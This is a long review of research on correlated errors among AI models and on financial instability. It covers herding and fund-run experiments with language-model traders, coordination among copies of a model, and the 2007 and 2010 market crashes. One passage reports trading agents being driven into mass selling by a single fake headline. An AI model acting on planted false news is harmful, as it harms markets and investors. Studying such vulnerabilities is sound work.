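The fundamental value in these simulations follows a fixed schedule that forecasts don't affect. Traders only have to compare it with the price, not guess what others will expect. If they all think the value is 1 lower than it is, the price ends up about 1 too low. But in the positive-feedback market of the first section, a lasting shared forecast error of 1 moved the price by 20.

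The commentary experiment is therefore a good test of what a shared error does once it exists, but not of self-reference. It doesn't show whether similar agents would produce such an error on their own, as they did in the previous section's bubbles, which formed without an outside shock. It may also understate the harm false commentary could do in a self-referential market, where falling prices would seem to confirm it.

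Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated markets with agents based on the measured decisions of three language models. All three models sold their entire position after reading one fake headline. With 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. In other runs, which contained no false news, the agents reacted to the same falling price by selling, which lowered the price further and deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

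### Similar ways of reading a market

Traders can disagree from day to day and still overlook the same risk. Suppose two agents look only at price trends and trading volume, and one expects trends to continue while the other expects them to reverse. Their forecasts will often be opposite, but neither will notice if lenders start calling in loans.

Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, try to measure this kind of similarity. Their agents forecast in two steps. The first step, the representation, turns raw market data into a set of features, and the second weights those features to forecast the next return. The distance between two representations is the typical difference between their features over a chosen range of market conditions. Qiu and Han measure the distance between forecasts in the same way and show that

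forecast distance ≤ C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (representation distance)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. This puts a ceiling on disagreement, but the ceiling is low only if the weights are similar too. The two agents above have identical features and opposite weights. Still, agents with the same features learn their weights from the same returns, so the weights may well converge.

In the market model, the fundamental value drifts at random, and orders push the price away from it. Orders move the price more when the market maker, the firm that takes the other side of trades, already holds a large position. Agents hold more when recent volatility is low, and they adjust their holdings gradually. Qiu and Han expect similar agents to produce smooth price trends in calm periods, which lower measured volatility and encourage larger positions. A shock would then raise volatility and make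 the agents all sell at once.

The draft's most useful proposed test would compare two populations of AI traders whose forecasts are equally varied, but one of which has more similar representations. If the idea is right, the two should behave alike in calm markets, and the one with more similar representations should suffer more in a shock. The draft describes this and other simulations but reports no results from them. It also predicts that risk rises sharply once representations come within some critical distance of one another. This is still a hypothesis, although the policy section calls it a finding.

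Experiments on real language models provide a little evidence about how similar they are internally. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.25 between the models' answers and 0.28 between the probes' verdicts. The internal verdicts were therefore no more independent than the answers, though the test used fixed claims and did not involve a market under stress.

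### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the broadest measurements. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two of the 71 models tested were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

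Models from the same company agreed significantly more often on both sets, by about 2 percentage points on the first and 7 on the second. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had only three same-company pairs, which would make effects of that size very hard to detect, so the two studies don't really conflict. Company names can also mislead. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them.

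*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that better models are more similar, using a measure that accounts for differences in accuracy. In multiple-choice tests, part of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same correct answer, so they will appear to share an error.

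*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models, which anyone can download, than with one another. Mixing the two groups might therefore add more variety than switching between leading companies' models.

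Few studies use forecasting questions. In the 568-question study described in the first section, Spiro calculated that three models with an error correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 113 forecasting questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities. Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained specifically for forecasting differed more, and the best combination of five forecasts included both. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, so its value came mainly from being different.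 These figures are rough because there were so few questions.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause of the similarity among AI forecasters. They had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on quiz questions in a simulated market. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was right slightly less often than a single copy alone. Using 40 copies didn't help.

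The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. After this training, the error correlation between copies in one family of models, Tulu 3, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. The small model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, so better performance doesn't explain its higher correlation. However, the quiz was built around popular misconceptions, so it may exaggerate how much models err together on ordinary forecasts.

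The table also includes figures from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). The last column is 1/ρ, the number of independent forecasters that an unlimited supply of different models could be worth.

| Task | ρ, same model or developer's family | ρ, different models or families | Most independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting questions (Spiro) | – | 0.77 | 1.3 |
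| Mixed test questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Quiz questions (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| True or false claims, read by probes (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.8 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some studies score answers as right or wrong and Spiro scores probabilities. Even so, the benefit of switching between models ranges from substantial to none, and no row suggests that the models are close to independent.

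Studies differ on how similar models' forecasts are. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, used six leading models to predict stock returns from news headlines and found substantial, systematic differences between models from different companies. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, found that the stock-price predictions of eight older models were mostly strongly correlated. McClellan didn't check whether the predictions were accurate, so some of that agreement may have come from models being right.

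### What an average correlation misses

A correlation measures how errors vary together, so it leaves out any constant bias. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation of 0.77 does not include this average bias. Yet strong positive feedback magnifies a lasting shared bias more than any other kind of error.

Human traders might not offset such a bias. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the same site tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. The comparison covers only five subject areas, and the human crowd was much more accurate overall than the models.

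Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure rests on just 17 problems, but in general two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and different chances of unanimous failure. The variance formula therefore gives the typical disturbance to a price, but not how often a market will have nobody on the other side of a trade.

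The mix of models that trade may also differ from the mix in use. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, Mistral agents went from trading at 14 per cent of opportunities to 75 per cent. Their share of all orders rose from 18 to 57 per cent, and the market moved from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders.

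In a larger experiment with six other events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion. On average, this shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from some model families to others, and about a seventh when they reworded the texts. In three of the six events, which families gained depended on the wording, so a regulator who knew which models traders had installed couldn't have predicted which models' errors would affect the price.

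## Herding and runs among AI investors

Agents that read a market the same way can make the same mistake without reacting to one another. Investors can also move together because each reacts to what the others do, or to what they expect the others to do. One standard case in economics is an information cascade, in which people ignore their own information and copy earlier choices. Another is a run, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to withdraw, which would leave less for anyone who stayed.

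### Copying earlier traders

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price stays at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two traders buy, the third can infer that both had good signals. Even with a bad signal, the third trader should value the asset at 70 and buy. Because the third trader would buy with either signal, the fourth learns nothing from that purchase, faces the same choice and buys too. If the first two signals were wrong, every later trader also buys an asset that will be worth 0.

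A price that fully reflects earlier trades prevents such copying. After two purchases it would be about 84, so a third trader with a bad signal would sell. Copying is profitable when the price adjusts too slowly. For example, the market maker who sets the price may think there is only a 15 per cent chance that anyone has news. Two purchases then raise the price only to 58, while an informed trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69 and so would buy despite the signal.

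In 2009, Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded under both kinds of price adjustment. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They ran each model separately and averaged the results. Agents stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, which shows whether the signal affected their decisions.

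| Decision | People, full price adjustment | Language models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Language models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
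| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The language models never herded in these markets. When they made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always went against the majority of earlier trades. People didn't herd much either. In a revised version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026), Hansen and Lee estimate that herding accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of the professionals' decisions. When prices adjusted slowly, more of the gap came from people choosing not to trade than from herding.

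Results also varied widely between the models behind these averages. With full adjustment, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 71 per cent. Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 followed theirs only 38 and 37 per cent of the time, less often than the professionals did.

The models avoided herding largely because they left earlier trades out of their calculations. In one market where the price adjusted slowly, four traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which would be correct for someone who had seen no trades. Counting the trades would have given 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was the better choice with either signal. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never chose it. Hansen and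 Lee estimate that people took only about a tenth of their own opportunities to herd profitably.

The same omission explains the trades against the majority. When the price had fallen to about 15.5, one agent bought even on a bad signal because it still valued the asset at 30. If every copy of a model calculates this way, they will all sell once the price is above 70 and all buy once it is below 30. This would restrain a bubble, but it would also keep the price from reaching the asset's true value when that value is 0 or 100. Since the copies would trade the same way whatever their signals, their trades would reveal as little as those in a cascade.

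### Teaching the models to herd

Hansen and Lee then added guidance to the prompt that stated when herding was optimal, though their summary describes it as guiding the agents to maximise profit. With slow price adjustment, the agents now herded in 47 per cent of decisions, out of the 82 per cent in which it was the best choice. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Without this guidance, agents cast as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits behaved much like agents given no role.

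Real traders don't have an adviser who knows when copying is optimal, so this result shows that the models can follow such advice but not that firms will be able to give it. If firms could, each would gain from using agents that herd, but prices would occasionally be far from the asset's true value. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each, using the guided agents' mix of decisions. In at least three-quarters of the markets, the final price was within about 0.13 of the true value. In the worst one, a cascade started from wrong signals and the final price was off by almost 100.

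The experiment gives every agent a separate signal, which matters a great deal when applying its results to a single-model market. If nine traders have independent signals that are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority will be misled about 10 per cent of the time. If all nine rely on one equally accurate model to judge whether news is good or bad, they will all be misled 30 per cent of the time, even though none of them copies anyone. Hansen and Lee acknowledge in the revised version that using AI to interpret news could make signals more alike.

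The models could also misread a signal together. The original experiment used white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers switched to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded against its signal in every decision, although the instructions gave the colours' meanings. Llama 3 sometimes herded, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

### A fund that investors can run on

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied runs with a simulated investment fund. It has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose to redeem their share now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, because it must sell in a hurry, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, staying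 pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays earns 1.2 if nobody redeems. If the other 29 active investors all redeem, an investor who stays earns about 0.79, so redeeming is better. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria. Redeeming is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do when θ is above about 0.76. Between those values, the outcome depends on what investors expect of one another.

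The researchers filled the fund with two kinds of AI investor. One was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 language model, called separately for each of the 30 investors. The other was a Q-learner, a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of the rewards from each action in each situation. When either kind of investor was the only one who could redeem, its switch from redeeming to staying came at a θ of about 0.5, as it should.

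In a group of 30, the Q-learners all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested when it was above. This is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to decide whether to redeem or stay by tossing a coin. The Q-learners probably arrived at it because they all choose at random early in training, so each one first learns among others who behave that way.

### The hot-stove effect

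Anand and colleagues then introduced the risk of default. The investments now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a steady 2θ. The average payoff was the same, so investors who cared only about averages would have behaved as before, and the language models did. But the Q-learners redeemed in large numbers at values of θ up to about 0.85, although staying was the better choice above 0.76.

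They did so because of how they learn. After each choice, a Q-learner moves its learned value for that action a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Five defaults in a row would reduce the learned value of staying from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the 1 from redeeming. The chance of five consecutive defaults is only about one in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 episodes. Once the learned value is below 1, the investor redeems and no longer finds out how staying would have turned out, except when it chooses at random. Random choices become rarer as training goes on, so the mistake may never be corrected.

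The organisation scholars Denrell and March named this the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In the fund, one investor's bad luck also affects the others, because the average payoff from staying falls as investors leave. At θ = 0.8, it falls from 1.6 to about 1.05 as the other investors leave, so a much shorter run of defaults can drive out those who remain.

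Further tests support this explanation. When investors recovered 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which they stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to below 0.76. A lower gain delayed the run but did not remove its cause. In another version, redeeming was also risky because the fund could run out of cash and leave late redeemers with nothing. The Q-learners still redeemed even more, up to a θ of about 0.95, because a mass withdrawal hurt investors who stayed more than those who redeemed.

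The effect depends on investors learning only from their own payoffs. In practice, an investor who has left a fund can still find out whether it defaulted, and a developer could train an algorithm on the fund's whole record. The result is therefore a warning about one way of training algorithms, not necessarily about every trading system that uses reinforcement learning.

### Why identical language models disagreed

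The language models never redeemed from a strong fund. Between 0.5 and 0.76, however, some redeemed and others stayed, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions and a temperature of zero. Small numerical differences between runs were enough to change the model's reasoning.

Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each one expected. Investors stayed if they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. They redeemed if they expected a retreat to safety, thought redeeming and staying were equally likely, or planned for the worst case. Their arithmetic was almost always correct. At θ = 0.6, for example, they worked out that staying pays as long as fewer than 20 others redeem, and disagreed only about how many would.

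Such a split is less damaging than a full run. If ten investors redeem at θ = 0.6, those who stay earn about 1.13, which is still more than those who leave. But each investor chose once, without seeing the others' decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a partial run would have led the rest to redeem. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Hansen and Lee's traders mostly ignored what others had done, but capable models joined bubbles in the experiments of Saxena and colleagues.

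In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short article on the same experiments, Anand and colleagues conclude that an AI system's architecture, or how it makes decisions, can itself be a source of instability. But the two kinds of AI investor also differed in what they knew, since the language models read the payoff formula and played once, while the Q-learners had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. A language model that knew the fund only from a history of gains and defaults might also become too cautious.

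### How private signals can prevent two outcomes

The language models became more consistent when they were no longer given the exact value of θ. Each instead received a private signal, which was θ plus or minus a random error, and was told that the others' signals had separate errors. The theory of global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, explains why private signals can have this effect.

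Suppose the error is at most 0.05. An investor with a signal of 0.44 knows that θ is below 0.5 and redeems. An investor with a slightly higher signal can't be sure that θ is below 0.5, but knows that many others may have signals low enough to redeem, which is a reason to redeem too. The same reasoning applies to the next signal up. At the other end, investors with very high signals are certain to stay, which encourages those just below them to stay. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, much as the reasoning of Guesnerie's farmers narrowed a range of prices to one.

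An investor exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether the others' signals are mostly higher or mostly lower, so any number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The cutoff is the value of θ at which staying pays an average of 1 across those 30 possibilities, which is about 0.57 for this fund. If selling assets quickly cost 35 per cent extra instead of 25, the cutoff would rise to about 0.61, so investors would redeem from a somewhat stronger fund.

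When they received private signals, all 30 language-model investors reasoned in terms of a cutoff, but they did not always act alike. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals fell on different sides of the cutoff. The formula predicts about 22 redemptions on average at that θ. Across the full range of θ, redemptions followed the theory closely.

The prompt described the signals in the standard textbook form, and some of the agents identified the problem as a global game in their reasoning. They may therefore have been recalling a textbook solution. Anand and colleagues tried a plain-language prompt only for the version without private signals, so it is unclear whether ordinary news reports, which also give investors slightly different information, would produce the same agreement.

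In the working paper, the Q-learners' response to private signals depended on how precise the signals were, although the short article calls the learners "unresponsive." Without default risk, Q-learners with very precise signals switched at about the cutoff the theory predicts. With signal errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed more than predicted. Investors with low signals redeemed, which lowered the payoff for those who had stayed and taught them to value staying less. But differences between signals kept some investors in the fund and prevented a full run in the middle range.

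This works only if the signals are private. If every copy of a model gets the same estimate of θ from a common data feed, each can infer that the others have it too, and "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both possible again. A common feed would thus remove the differences between signals that led the language models to a common rule.

### Can copies predict one another?

An investor that knew what its copies would do wouldn't need private signals. *When Machines Meet Each Other* gives some evidence on how well language models predict a group of agents running on the same model. Fifty GPT-5 agents forecast how many of them would join an activity at a given price. Each had a different personal value for joining, from 0 to 49, and each extra participant made joining more attractive by either 0.25 or 0.75. Because the personal values are one unit apart, 0.25 and 0.75 are also the values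 of the feedback coefficient α.

The agents had enough information to calculate the equilibrium, but without a history of past rounds, their forecasts were typically off by 6.7 participants at α = 0.25 and by 14 at α = 0.75. Always guessing 25 would have given a typical error of about 17. The agents expected too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high.

We would expect this pattern from agents that stop reasoning early. An agent might start by assuming that everyone will forecast 25, then work out how many would join. At α = 0.75, its answer responds to the price only 25 per cent as strongly as the equilibrium does. If it then takes that answer as everyone's forecast and repeats the step, the figure rises to 44 per cent. GPT-5's forecasts responded 39 per cent as strongly. At α = 0.25, one step gives 75 per cent and two give 94 per cent, and the figure for GPT-5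 was 83 per cent. In both cases the agents behaved as if they had taken between one and two steps. This calculation doesn't show that they reasoned this way, but such reasoning would explain why their errors grew with the strength of the feedback.

Agents can make up for shallow reasoning by learning from past rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested whether GPT-5 was reasoning about the other agents or extending patterns from past rounds. They presented similar sets of prices in different orders. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the order shouldn't matter to an agent that works out the equilibrium. The table gives the typical error in participants.

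| Order of prices | α = 0.25, shortest history | α = 0.25, longest history | α = 0.75, shortest history | α = 0.75, longest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Jumping, with smaller and smaller jumps | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Jumping, with larger and larger jumps | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

The order mattered a great deal, which is evidence against pure reasoning. When prices jumped, agents given a short history did worse than agents given none. A longer history cut the error by about half or more in three of the four cases with jumping prices, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that its benefit largely disappears without a steady trend. The study doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. It has the same authors and many identical figures, so it appears to use the same data.

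### When agents know they are dealing with copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told thirteen language models that the other players were running on the same model. The players chose once and couldn't communicate. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 the worst possible result.

In two-player games, copies of a model were generally good at making the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best joint result in five of seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. When players had to make different choices to do well, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5. Each copy tended to reason its way to the same option as its partner. This resembles the overshooting in markets with strongly negative feedback.

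The models' success with one partner didn't carry over to groups. For games with four to six players, the researchers tested only the open-weight models. When there were three actions to choose from, nearly all of these models scored below 0 in most kinds of game. A fund with 30 active investors is a much larger group, though its investors have only two choices.

Knowing that its partner is a copy can even make a model worse at coordinating, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* found with a signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell a partner which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Since they haven't agreed on what the light means, the sensible choice is to give up 5 to reveal the animal, which leaves a certain gain of 5. GPT-5.2 did this about 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt added that the partner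 was an identical copy, it did so only about 5 per cent of the time and nearly always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw, so the partner couldn't tell which it was. But Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and could coordinate with its own copies.

Copies therefore agree most easily when one option stands out to all of them, as it does in the fund when θ is high or low. In the middle range, staying invested could bring a better joint outcome but redeeming is safer, and the investors can't infer from being identical which consideration their copies will find more persuasive.

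### What an irrelevant announcement might do

An irrelevant public announcement could settle that question. If a screen showed every investor the same coloured light before they chose, and they all took red to mean "redeem", a red light would cause a run on a fund with a θ of 0.6 but would not affect one with a θ of 0.9. In the earlier theory, such a light is a sunspot. The signals in Hansen and Lee's markets and in the fund carried real information, so neither experiment directly tests the effect of an irrelevant signal. Arifovic and colleagues did test it directly, with people.

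The two experiments suggest that wording would matter. Reversing the colours changed how two of Hansen and Lee's four models traded, although the colours had no effect on payoffs. Anand and colleagues found that fewer language models redeemed when the prompt replaced the fund with an abstract choice between actions A and B with the same payoffs. An announcement that sounds like bad news might therefore coordinate copies of a model without the practice periods used in the experiment with people. A plain coloured light might coordinate copies of a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which responds consistently to an arbitrary signal, but not copies of one like GPT-5.2.

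Q-learners would probably respond less to the light at first. They would need it among their inputs, and would then learn a separate value for staying under each colour. Since they choose at random early in training whatever the colour, they should arrive at the same cutoff for both. But if more defaults happened to occur under the red light, they could learn to run when it was red, and would then stop collecting the evidence that might correct them.

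## Evidence from algorithms already in use

In a laboratory, experimenters can fill a market with copies of one model and watch the price. Attributing a real crash to shared AI forecasts requires more evidence. It must show that traders used similar models, that the models led them to similar trades, and that those trades moved prices. It must also show that the new prices changed the forecasts in a way that produced more of the same trades.

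Similar trades alone are weak evidence that traders use similar models. If a bank reports a large loss, traders with quite different models may all sell its shares because they read the same news.

### The monoculture argument

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada make the best-known case that shared AI models endanger the financial system. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they argue that AI amplifies the system's existing weaknesses, namely heavy borrowing, shortages of ready cash, and positions that outsiders can't see. This happens partly because AI systems draw on common data and act quickly, and partly because selling in a crisis is more profitable the more others sell. They conclude that crises will become faster and more severe.

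The monoculture comes from the cost of building AI. A leading model requires computing power, data and specialists that few companies can afford, so most banks and funds will probably rent one from the same few suppliers. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that they also buy their data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P. Models that anyone can download only partly reduce this similarity, because their developers train them on much the same material. Supervisors may use these models too, and would then overlook the same risks as the firms they supervise.

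Danielsson's rule of thumb is that a bank pursues profit on about 999 days in 1,000 and survival on the other one. When a shock arrives, the bank has to judge how severe it is. It should hold its assets or buy more if the shock is mild, but sell before everyone else does if it is severe. Banks that use the same model are more likely to make the same judgment, and one bank's sales can convince the others that the shock is severe. But the banks could also all decide to stay in the market, in which case AI would steady it.

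The weakest step in the argument is Danielsson's claim that people are more varied than AI models and therefore more stabilizing. In laboratory experiments, people's forecasts soon converged under positive feedback, and most human groups produced bubbles in a market where several language models later produced none.

It is also unclear how similar AI users' information will be. In the Atlanta Fed panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the finance professor Thierry Foucault mentioned an online marketplace that offers investors more than 4,000 data sets. Funds that run the same algorithm on different data sets may get different signals. This variety helps only if funds choose different data, and the most profitable data sets will presumably attract the most buyers.

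### August 2007

Danielsson cites the August 2007 losses of quantitative hedge funds, which used computer models to choose shares, as a precedent. Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others (they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less). A general rise or fall in the market was supposed to have little effect on them.

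The funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week using a simple, broadly similar strategy. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. It normally made a small, steady profit, and in 2006 its daily return had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 per cent.

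| Day | Return of the test strategy | Return of the S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | 0.50% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | 1.44% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday, August 10 | 5.92% | 0.04% |

Real funds reported losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month up to then. They lost more than the test strategy largely because they had borrowed to enlarge their positions. A fund whose portfolio was four times as large as the test strategy's for each dollar of its own money would have lost about 27 per cent from Tuesday to Thursday. Friday's rebound would have reduced that loss to about 4 per cent if the fund had kept its whole portfolio, but only to about 16 per cent if it had sold half on Thursday night to limit its risk.

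Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund or trading desk quickly sold a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. The sale lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. Analysts at investment banks also blamed simultaneous selling and a shortage of buyers.

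In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to trace the selling. It seems to have begun in July, with a short burst on the morning of August 1 and a longer one from the market's opening on August 6 until 1 p.m. From August 8, traders who normally profit by taking the other side of such sales also appear to have pulled back. Khandani and Lo stress in both papers that their evidence is indirect.

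A thought experiment in the 2007 paper shows that common positions are enough to cause such a collapse, even when the rule behind them predicts nothing. In it, several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all of them lose money because they hold the same positions.

Common models probably explain why the positions were so alike. The funds that suffered most seem to have been those whose portfolios overlapped most with the one being sold, and funds that used similar methods had the most similar portfolios. Crowding had also grown. The test strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, as more money pursued the same opportunities, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. The strategy had hardly been affected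 when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble in August 1998.

But the funds sold because they had lost money, and nothing suggests that they were acting on changed forecasts for the shares. The episode therefore wasn't a case of forecasts reinforcing themselves. Friday's rebound suggests that the forecasts still had some value. If the funds shared a harmful error, it was in their estimates of risk, which they based on past price movements. Those movements couldn't show what would happen if many similar funds sold at once.

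### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value.

The official report by two American regulators, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traced the start of the crash to one seller. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

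This rule created its own feedback loop. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell about 4,500 in the next. If volume doubled, its sales target would double too, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Heavy trading usually makes it easier to sell without moving the price, but that afternoon it was partly a sign of market distress.

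By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. E-mini prices steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price drops to a chosen level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

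Many people suspected high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, including the account behind each one. The relationship between these traders' positions and price changes was the same during the crash as before it. They and slower market makers bought as prices fell, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell.

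The data company Nanex disputed part of the official account. It argued that the seller's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would make the program a less likely cause. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work that found about half of its orders were the more aggressive kind, which don't wait for a buyer.

The selling in the flash crash was mechanical. The large seller's program followed trading volume and the stop-loss orders followed prices, and neither required a forecast. A stop-loss order has the same effect as a trend follower who sells after a fall, so a market full of stop-loss orders can fall in much the same way as one full of trend-following AI agents. But the flash crash is evidence about simple rules and a shortage of buyers, and it doesn't show what similar AI models would do.

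### How much trading AI already does

Estimates of AI's role in markets vary widely because they measure different things. The figures below come from *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), an article by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, and the longer study it is based on.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| American share trading done by algorithms of any kind | About 70% |
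| American futures trading done by algorithms of any kind | More than half |
| Trading algorithms on the Euronext exchange that use some machine learning, according to trading firms | 80 to 100% |
| Value of the American stock market held in AI-driven exchange-traded funds | Under 0.003% |

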